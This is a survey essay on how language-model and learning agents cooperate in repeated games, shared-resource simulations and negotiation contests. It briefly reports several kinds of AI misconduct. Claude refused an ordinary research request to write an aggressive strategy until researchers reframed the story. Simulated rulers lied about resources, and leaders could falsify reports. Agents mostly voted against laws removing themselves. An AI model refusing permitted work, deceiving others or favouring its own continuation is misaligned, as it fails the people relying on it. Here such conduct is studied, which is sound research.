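A test against more strategies isn't necessarily a better one. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) report that language models playing against 240 classical strategies did at least as well as the best of them, such as tit for tat. They judge this by the number of wins and the difference between the two players' scores. Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, so it does badly on both measures however many points it collects.

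The study's main text also doesn't name the models. It compares how fast the models and ten people adapt when an opponent changes strategy, but gives contradictory results about which were faster. The reported payoffs can't be points per round. A player who cooperates 81% of the time can average at most 3.4 points, even if the opponent never defects, but the study reports 4.25 for such a player.

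### Playing for a team

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested the theory that, in people, repeated dealings and rivalry between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone. They used three small open models and called the moves "action_a" and "action_b". In each tournament, six copies of one model played under one of three conditions. In the first condition (the first column of the table), each copy tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, the copies formed two teams of three, played only against the other team, and tried to get the highest team score. In the third, they played teammates as well as rivals, and tried to maximise both their personal and team scores.

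| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the last condition, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. But players who care about the team's score face no dilemma when they meet a teammate. Cooperating raises the pair's total from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the teammate defects. These two models also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when they didn't yet know whether the opponent was a teammate. Since two of a player's five opponents were teammates, cooperating may simply have been a sensible bet.

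Tonini and Galke report no winner, because players could leave a match early and so did not all play the same number of rounds.

### Writing a whole strategy

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each. The models wrote them in English, and GPT-4o turned them into Python programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. People can inspect and test such a strategy before anyone uses it, which they can't do when a model chooses its move in each round.

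The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The first described the game plainly, the second asked the model to criticise and rewrite the strategy it had produced from the plain prompt, and the third hid the game inside a story, such as a trade negotiation. One story was originally about academics who could share or hide their findings, but Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. Claude was willing once the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

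The neutral strategies were almost the same as the cooperative ones. Both usually opened with cooperation and then played something like tit for tat. Aggressive strategies usually opened with defection, which lowered their scores. Among the strategies GPT-4o wrote from the plain prompt, an aggressive one averaged 2.09 points a round against a cooperative one, which averaged 1.55, while two cooperative strategies playing each other averaged 3.00. Like Press and Dyson's extortioners, the aggressive strategies beat their opponents but scored less than they could have by cooperating. Against 11 standard programs written by people, the cooperative and neutral strategies did well and the aggressive ones did poorly, though GPT-4o's aggressive strategies improved a lot after it criticised and rewrote them.

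Claude's plain cooperative strategies did poorly with noise. When 10% of moves went wrong, they averaged only 2.07 points against one another, less than the 2.25 that two copies of tit for tat average in the long run. GPT-4o's plain cooperative strategies averaged 2.62.

Willis and colleagues then let the three attitudes compete in a population of twelve players. In each match, a player used a strategy picked at random from its attitude's set. After every round-robin, a copy of one player replaced another, with high scorers more likely to be copied, until only one attitude was left. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*. The table shows how often the aggressive players took over when each attitude started with four players. If all attitudes scored the same, this would happen a third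 of the time.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Plain prompt | Plain prompt, noise | Rewritten | Rewritten, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 19% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 16% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 21% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 27% | 32% |

### Which findings survived newer models?

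Several of the 2025 results held up. Aggressive strategies usually lost without noise, and noise helped them with every model and prompt. Asking a model to improve its strategy also made the aggressive ones more successful, mostly because the rewritten versions cooperated more and so provoked less retaliation.

The starting population favours cooperation because two-thirds of it is either cooperative or neutral, and the neutral strategies behave like the cooperative ones. The researchers therefore also ran populations that began with eight aggressive players out of twelve. Without noise, aggressive strategies took over in 12% to 65% of the newer models' runs, below the 67% expected by chance. With noise, they took over in 52% to 77%.

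GPT-4o wrote better aggressive strategies than Claude did in 2025, but this contrast between companies did not persist in 2026. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies averaged 1.89 points against its own cooperative ones, while GPT-5.4 Mini's averaged only 1.08 against its own.

Zúñiga Bolívar nevertheless concludes that a model's maker predicts the outcome better than its generation does, but the table gives this little support. With the plain prompt and no noise, models from three companies tied at 2%, and the only one that stood out, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed as much from Google's other model as from the rest. Each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, whereas Willis and colleagues had used GPT-4o to code all the strategies, so some of the differences may come from programming.

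A much larger study found big differences between companies, but these changed from one model version to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with random labels for the moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over successive versions. OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. A year earlier, Payne and Alloui-Cros had described OpenAI's models as trusting and Google's as ruthless, a description that would have been wrong for several of the two companies' models in this study.

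Affonso overstates how much defection rose from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. By his own figures, it went from about 50% of moves to 94%, which is less than double, but he writes that a company upgrading from the first model to the second would see 33 times as much defection.

The same model can cooperate at very different rates in different tournaments. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated between 2% and 93% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments and 28.5% of the time in Affonso's. GPT-4o mini cooperated at least 87% of the time in every one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, but 50% of the time in Affonso's. The opponents, the labels and the length of the matches all differed, so it's impossible to say which mattered most.

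None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Play changed too much and too irregularly between earlier generations to predict how the newer models would play.

### Are the models reciting a famous game?

Language models are trained on many texts about Axelrod's tournaments, so a model might cooperate and retaliate simply because it has learned that tit for tat won. Payne and Alloui-Cros think this can't explain their results, because the random endings and unfamiliar opponents, including other language models, created situations that no text describes. Models that had presumably learned from the same literature also played differently from one another.

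These arguments show that the models didn't look up a finished answer, but a model could still be recalling a general rule and applying it. In one match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini justified cooperating by describing tit for tat as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, which is how Axelrod explained its success. Gemini had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, so it applied familiar advice to a match too short for it to work.

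A better test is to disguise the game. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) called the moves L and R and never mentioned cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma to the models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, asking each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. All five usually cooperated in the first round, kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and usually defected after being exploited.

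The models might still have recognised the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the researchers changed them. Mutual cooperation now earned 10 points, mutual defection x, a lone defector 10 + x and a lone cooperator 0. As x rises towards 10, mutual cooperation gains less over mutual defection, and most of the models cooperated less. Claude, the exception, used the same strategy for every x below 10. Neither Claude nor Llama responded to changes in the chance that the match would end, while Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as that chance rose.

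Claude's strategy was to cooperate unless the opponent had just exploited it. Like win-stay lose-shift, this strategy is no longer an equilibrium if there is any chance of the match ending, because an opponent then gains slightly by defecting.

A known last round is another useful test, because defecting in it earns more whatever the opponent does. In matches of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four models never defected. Affonso found a similar split among newer models. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not reason backwards from the end. However, choosing to defect in the last round doesn't require backward reasoning, because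 comparing that round's payoffs is enough.

Together, the tests suggest that models aren't only reciting what they have read, since they reciprocate even without the famous names and most adjust to new payoffs. But none of the five models in Pal and colleagues' study adjusted sensibly in every test.

### The same game with different numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change a game, so a player who works out the best move from the payoffs should play the same way for cents as for thousands of dollars. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used this as a test of language models, and Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a large scale in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Two copies of the same model played each other in each of 10,000 ten-round matches, with payoffs multiplied by factors from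 0.01 to 1,000. The prompts were in five languages, and each player also received one line describing it as cooperative or selfish.

The first two columns of figures show each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales. The last two show the cooperation rate of the "cooperative" players minus that of the "selfish" players, in percentage points. A negative number means the selfish players cooperated more.

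| Model | Lowest | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", smallest payoffs | Effect of "cooperative", larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's play changed with the scale of the payoffs, and Grok's changed greatly. The changes went in different directions, so an average over all five models hides most of the effect. The biggest changes came at the smallest payoffs, where the prompt shows numbers below 1. Han and colleagues can't tell whether the models react to the size of the numbers or to the way they are written.

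Even more oddly, players described as selfish often cooperated more. Han and colleagues don't know why, but the way they presented the game may be part of the reason. The numbers were penalties to keep low, as in the original story about prisoners. If a model mistook them for points to collect, a selfish player would choose the move that the study counts as cooperation, and a player trying to cooperate would choose the move that it counts as defection. The researchers checked that their software scored the moves correctly, but this did not show that the models understood the game.

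The same problem complicates the comparison of languages. For every model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and the most cooperative language differed from model to model. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties and then told the players to maximise their reward, so the differences may come from this wording rather than the language.

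### One sentence can change the strategy

Pal and colleagues also added single sentences to their neutral prompt:

| Model | Neutral prompt | "Maximize your own number of points" | "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cooperates unless just exploited | Defects almost always | Always defects |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Close to win-stay lose-shift | Defects almost always | Always defects |
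| GPT-4o | Cooperates only after mutual cooperation | Defects almost always | Always defects |
| GPT-5 | Between Claude's strategy and win-stay lose-shift | Win-stay lose-shift with some randomness | Defects, with some hesitation in the first round |
| Llama 3.3 | Close to generous tit for tat | Cooperates only after mutual cooperation | Defects, with some hesitation in the first round |

It's reasonable for a model to defect when asked to exploit someone. The results in the middle column are more worrying, because always defecting scores poorly against an opponent who retaliates, and someone setting up an agent might well ask it to maximise points. The instruction "Try to get more points than the other agent" had a similar effect, making four of the five models always defect. Axelrod's students had made the same mistake without such an instruction.

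These differences between prompts are as large as many of the differences between models. A cooperation rate therefore reflects both the model and its instructions, and studies that use only one prompt can't separate their effects.

### Do the stated reasons explain the moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their total score, but the models mostly cooperated. These models wrote an explanation before each move, while Pal and colleagues asked for only a single letter. Writing explanations may have made the models think further ahead, though the two studies also used different models and prompts.

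Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a tenth of the explanations. About three-quarters of the explanations from OpenAI's models discussed the opponent's behaviour, as did about three-quarters of those from Google's. About 95% of Google's mentioned the length of the match, compared with 76% of OpenAI's, which fits the way they played. When the match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini nearly always mentioned that chance and nearly always defected. GPT-4o mini sometimes mentioned it too, but then argued that cooperating would build trust.

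The researchers believe that the explanations shape the moves and aren't just justifications added afterwards. Their best evidence is that the models acted on mistakes in their explanations. In one match, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had defected in the previous round, and then cooperated. Gemini also miscalculated the length of a match and made the move that the wrong number supported. The explanation could plausibly influence the move because the model writes the explanation first.

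But a few striking cases among almost 32,000 decisions can't show how often this happens. An explanation can also agree with a move without causing it, because both follow from the same tendency to cooperate. Researchers could test for this by changing the explanation, for example by correcting the expected number of rounds, and seeing whether the move changes. Payne and Alloui-Cros did not try this, nor did they test how the same models played without explaining their moves.

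## Do learning agents and language models cooperate in groups?

Tit for tat works between two players because its retaliation hurts only the player who defected. In a group, someone who stops cooperating to punish a free rider also hurts everyone who was cooperating.

The standard model of this problem is the public goods game. Each of N players receives e tokens and puts some number of them, c, into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by α, which is more than 1 but less than N, and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Each player's payoff is

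payoff = e − c + α × (total contributions) / N

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran this game with seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each contributed token grows to 1.6, but the player who gave it gets back only about 0.23 tokens. If all seven contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens instead of 20. If one contributes nothing and the other six still contribute everything, that player gets 47.4 and the others get 27.4 each.

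If one of the six then retaliates by also contributing nothing, the original free rider loses 4.6 tokens, but so does each of the five remaining contributors, and the retaliator gains 15.4. Anyone who sees only the contributions can't tell the retaliator from another free rider. If one more player stops contributing, the last four contributors get 18.3 tokens each, less than if nobody had contributed. Groups therefore need a way to penalise free riders without hurting everyone else, such as fines, reputations or enforceable agreements.

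### Paying to punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested rewards and punishments in groups of seven copies of the same language model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent first chose between two institutions. Members of one could reward and punish each other from a separate allowance of 20 tokens. Each token spent gave another member 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment.

If six contributors each spend a token on punishing a lone free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens, more than the 15.4 it gained. But each contributor would save a token by leaving the punishment to the others, so contributors have an incentive to free ride on punishment too.

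The prompt explained the rules without giving the agents a goal. The first row below comes from an earlier experiment with people.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Almost never by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
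| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tend to become free riders. That conclusion fits the two o1 models better than o3-mini, whose average contribution rose as it reasoned more.

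With high reasoning, o3-mini earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 that each agent would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. Contributions and rewards can't lower a group's total, so the loss must have come from punishments, each of which destroys four tokens. The ordinary models mostly gave rewards, which only move tokens from one member to another but can still encourage contributions.

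### Sharing a lake

People can also free-ride by taking too much from a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates this problem in an environment called GovSim. In its fishing task, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. The other two tasks use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

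A group survives if its resource lasts 12 months. Across the three tasks, GPT-4o survived in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other eight models in the main results never survived, and most of them exhausted the resource in the first month.

Conversation helped the models cooperate. When the researchers stopped the four most successful models from talking, overuse of the shared resource rose by 22%. But agreements were fragile. When a newcomer that was told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

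Many of the failures may have been arithmetic mistakes. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence warning the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and groups lasted four months longer on average. The researchers describe this as a form of moral reasoning that considers what would happen if everybody did the same, but the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many models couldn't work out. A separate test measured whether a model could choose a sustainable catch on its own, and the scores accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time.

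In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing task and found that DeepSeek-V3 also survived every run. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but lasted all 12 months with the extra sentence.

They then kept the task's mathematical structure but changed the story to housemates who have to take out the rubbish. Eight of the eleven models survived every run, compared with three in the fishing task. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. The models had probably seen chore rotas in training, which may have reduced the calculation they had to do.

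The researchers also mixed models within a group. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents could survive with one GPT-4o-mini, which took too much at first but cut back after the others objected. Three DeepSeek-V3 agents with two GPT-4o-minis survived in only one of three runs, because the damage was done before the agents first talked. Four GPT-4-turbo agents, which always survived among themselves, lasted less than four months on average with a single GPT-4o-mini.

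### Kings, elections and laws

In GovSim, all the agents have equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) compared groups of four equal agents with groups that had a ruler. A boss moves last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit as they do. A king also moves last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and can lie about it. The table shows how often the pool lasted 12 rounds.

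| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Different payoffs may explain why GPT-4o-mini got a perfect score among equals but collapsed in GovSim. Borah's agents earned a third of whatever they took plus a quarter of whatever the group left behind. Taking 3 units therefore earned an agent 1 point but lost it 0.75, a net gain of only 0.25. In GovSim, an agent earns from a fish only by catching it.

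Most of the kings also seem to have hurt themselves. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took nearly everything in the first round, and the four agents earned 42 points in total, compared with 953 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 survived every run when there was a limit on how much the ruler could take, and none without one.

Leaders can also help. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed policies, and the other agents voted. Elected leadership increased survival time by 129% and the group's total catch by 55%. Leaders could guide the discussion and publish a harvest report, which they could falsify, but every agent still chose its own catch. Voters could replace them in the next round and usually preferred candidates who put the group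 first. Borah's kings had far more power, and nobody could remove them, so the two studies don't really conflict.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make binding rules. Five agents shared a lake, and each needed seven units of fish a round to avoid starving. They could propose laws, written as short Python programs, and a law took effect if a majority voted for it. Laws could limit catches, impose fines, pay poorer members or remove a member.

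Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When there was plenty of fish, groups with laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups without them. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons in the study (p = 0.21).

In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could sustainably yield only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. Groups with laws avoided starvation in 2.5% of runs, and groups without laws never did. The agents often proposed removing someone, but across all versions of the game they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the agent to be removed.

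Two changes raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. One was letting the models reason at length, and every group that succeeded this way removed members. The other was giving the group a reserve of 100 units. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the reserve shared it out and kept all five members.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points.

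In that public goods game, everyone gets 1.5 points if all three contribute. If one doesn't, the free rider gets 2 and the others get 1. The agents could propose contracts and vote on them. If they agree that anyone who doesn't contribute must give each of the other two half a point, a contributor ends up with 1.5 points and a free rider with 1, whatever the others do. Even a selfish player should then contribute.

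The agents could also vote for a mediator, a program that moves for any player who delegates the decision to it. A good mediator contributes for everyone if all the players delegate and for nobody otherwise, so free riders can't exploit those who delegate.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from an evolutionary calculation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

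| Mechanism | Average score | After evolution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Software enforced the contracts and carried out the mediators' plans, so the agents didn't have to trust one another. The scores therefore show that the models could design and recognise good agreements, but not that they would keep a promise they could break. Three of the four games had only two players, so the averages are better evidence about pairs than about groups.

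Reputation did surprisingly badly. Partners changed every round, and each agent could see what its new partners had done in the last three rounds. A record of only an agent's own moves doesn't show whether it was free riding or refusing to cooperate with a free rider. Adding the records of past partners lowered the scores, even though it should solve this problem. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories poorly. A reputation system also needs agents to favor partners who have cooperated, but the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet.

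Evolution made cooperation rarer without a mechanism and much more common with one, as models that did poorly, such as GPT-4o, lost their share of the population. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which language-model agents developed various social norms through repeated play combined with selection between generations.

### Contests with unfamiliar partners

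Many of these experiments put copies of one model together, which makes it easier for the agents to settle on the same plan. Two open contests tested whether agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

The 2023 Melting Pot contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, was for agents that learn by trial and error. It drew more than 600 participants in over 100 teams, according to *Melting Pot Contest*, the organisers' report. The agents moved around two-dimensional worlds and could see only part of them. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, lists four games, including a version of the prisoner's dilemma and Clean Up, a public goods game in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. The organisers chose the winners by testing the agents with unfamiliar partners in scenarios that the entrants had not seen.

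*Beyond the high score* (2025), a later analysis of the entries, explains that the score was the submitted agents' average return, rescaled so that the worst of the organisers' baseline agents scored 0 and the best scored 1. Several entries beat the baselines. But the score left out what the agents' partners earned, so an agent could do well by exploiting them. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the submitted agents' returns with their partners' and argues that assessing cooperation requires other measures as well.

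Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that 197 people took part in the Concordia contest for language-model agents at NeurIPS 2024, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote the code around it that handled memory, planning and prompts. The contest therefore compared ways of using one model and provides little evidence about what stronger models can do.

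The agents talked and acted in five settings:

- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants playing social dilemmas on a reality show.

In "resident" tests, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group and had to cope with a few outsiders. In "visitor" tests, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' habits. The organisers tested the agents on 14 new scenarios and ranked them with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The best few then played one another.

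The average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline, a standard "rational agent". Some teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so these teams may have fitted their code too closely to those scenarios.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the abilities it seemed to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings labelled as requiring agents to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour. These labels are too coarse to identify the weak abilities with confidence. Persuasion applied to every setting except haggling, and coordination only to choosing a pub, so anything else that made those settings hard would also lower the score for that ability. A comparison of the agents provides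 better evidence about persuasion, which was the main strength separating the best agents from the baseline.

### Skill, willingness or obedience?

GPT-4o never contributed 5 tokens or fewer in the experiment with fines and rewards, but it free-rode about 80% of the time in CoopEval's public goods game without a mechanism. It had no assigned goal in the first experiment, which lasted 15 rounds. In CoopEval, its instructions were to maximise its own points in a single round, and contributing nothing is the best way to do that. A low score in that game may therefore only mean that the model followed its instructions. With a good contract in force, the same instructions favour cooperation, so a low score is more likely to reflect a lack of skill.

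The rules of the game may also explain why the studies found different effects of reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that some reasoning models free-rode more. In CoopEval, models defected in single rounds whether or not they reasoned. In Rehm's shrinking lake, reasoning helped groups survive. An agent that reasons about a public goods game may notice that free-riding pays, while one that reasons about the lake may notice that the whole group will starve. But the studies also used different models and prompts, and none tested this explanation directly.

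Rehm also measured how much an agent's willingness to make a sacrifice depends on the prompt. He asked the models to vote on the same law, which would permanently remove one agent from the group, with different short notes in the prompt. When the lake could not feed everyone and the law would remove the voter itself, 34% voted for it if the prompt had no note. Support rose to 91% with a note about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% with a note telling agents to act in their own interest.

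The way the law was presented also mattered. In another test, Rehm took a law from one of the simulations and varied when it would remove someone. Only 8% of votes favoured the law when a preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, compared with 55% when the removal would happen in a later round and the preview showed no effects. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so most had noticed what the law did.

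## What have negotiation competitions added?

Unlike a defector in a prisoner's dilemma, a negotiator can't exploit the other side without its consent, because a deal needs both sides to agree and either can walk away. Negotiators can also talk, and if they have several issues to settle, they can concede on one in return for a gain on another so that both come out ahead.

### A deal with two issues

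Suppose an employer and a job candidate are negotiating a salary between $50,000 and $60,000 and between one and five office days a week. The candidate mostly wants to work from home, so one office day is worth 70 points to them and the top salary 30. The employer mostly wants to save money, so the lowest salary is worth 70 points to it and five office days 30. The opposite end of each range is worth nothing, and terms in between earn points in proportion. If the talks fail, each side has another option worth 40 points, which is its walk-away value. Negotiation researchers call the option a BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

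| Outcome | Candidate | Employer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000, three office days | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| $50,000, one office day | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| $55,000, one office day | 85 | 35 | 120 |
| No deal | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The joint gain is what a deal adds to the total the two sides would have without it. Splitting both issues evenly produces a joint gain of 20 points. If each side gives way on the issue it cares less about, which negotiators call logrolling, the joint gain is 60. Each side's share is the part of the joint gain it gets, which is half in both of these deals. The candidate would prefer the third deal, but the employer would refuse it because 35 points is less than its walk-away value.

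The trade is easy to find in a table that shows both sides' points, but negotiators usually know only their own. Saying what you care about helps the other side find the trade, but it can also leave you with a worse deal. An employer who knows how much the candidate wants to work from home could insist on the lowest salary and two office days, which would give the employer 77.5 points and the candidate 52.5.

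### Programs that bargain

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. It began with seven participants and had attracted more than 850 in total by 2025, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. Two programs take turns making offers until one accepts, one walks away or time runs out. Each program knows only its own preferences, as *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) explains, and the programs meet in a round-robin.

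Most entrants, including the winners, have followed hand-written rules, according to *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024). A typical program starts by demanding nearly everything and asks for less as the deadline approaches. Some lower their demands steadily, while others use what are known as Boulware strategies and concede little until the end. Many programs also estimate the opponent's preferences from its offers. If the opponent never gives way on an issue, for example, that issue probably matters to it. Among offers that are equally good for itself, the program can then choose the one the opponent is most likely to accept.

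Reciprocity appeared early in negotiation competitions. *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (2016) describes a 2011 entrant called Nice Tit-for-Tat, which answered the opponent's concessions with its own. A cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma is easy to recognise, but Nice Tit-for-Tat needed a model of the opponent's preferences because an offer that looks generous may give up nothing the opponent values.

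In 2025, programs in the main league negotiated several deals in a row. In one scenario, a job hunter bargained with several employers over salary and office days and kept only the best deal. Each good deal raised the job hunter's walk-away value in the next negotiation. One of the two winners, RUFL, searched a tree of possible later deals. The other, SAC Agent, lowered its demands over time at a rate it had learned by trial and error.

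RUFL scored 0.714 when it negotiated the series of deals and 0.084 when it was one of the opponents, while SAC Agent scored 0.733 and 0.064. The final score was the average of a program's scores in the two roles, which was 0.399 for both programs. Giving more weight to either role would have broken the tie.

More elaborate programs didn't always do better. ANAC also has a supply-chain league, in which programs run factories and negotiate with suppliers and customers at the same time. Aydoğan and colleagues report that for the second year running, the league's winners relied more on simple rules suited to the simulation than on complex models of their opponents. One winner set its minimum prices by adding up expected manufacturing and storage costs.

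### What counts as winning?

*Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) scored programs in several ways in a tournament modelled on ANAC. Here are three of them:

| Program | Own score | Opponent's score | Total | Reached a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceder | 0.577 | 0.848 | 1.425 | 96% |
| Hardliner | 0.496 | 0.240 | 0.735 | 50% |
| Random counteroffers | 0.440 | 0.957 | 1.398 | 100% |

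The hardliner's own score is higher than the random program's, but its total is far lower. Its average implies that it got everything it wanted whenever it reached a deal, but the conceder scored higher because the hardliner's opponents refused half the time.

The order can change between runs with different entrants and scenarios. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026) lists an interim run from March in which the default program beat a Boulware program by 5,155 points to 4,686. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) lists a May run in which Boulware won by 5,075 to 4,862. In that run, Boulware scored zero in at least a quarter of its negotiations, while the default program never scored below 446. Someone who could tolerate only one bad deal might therefore still have preferred the default. The league had also changed its scoring rule, and in 2026 it rewarded programs for deceiving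 their opponents as well as for the deals they made.

### The MIT competition

In early 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a contest modelled on Axelrod's, in which people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a negotiating agent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 people from more than 40 countries took part and that their agents completed 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each of the 197 agents met every other agent twice, once in each role, in three exercises: selling a used chair, agreeing a rental contract and agreeing an employment contract.

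The chair negotiation was only about price, and each side had the alternative of dealing with a used-furniture shop. The researchers measured the value an agent claimed as the difference between the agreed price and that alternative. The two contracts covered several issues, so the agents could create value by trading concessions across them (logrolling). An agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and got 500 if there was no deal. The researchers measured the value created as the two sides' combined points. The ranking also included the opponent's satisfaction, as rated by AI agents, and how few messages the negotiation took.

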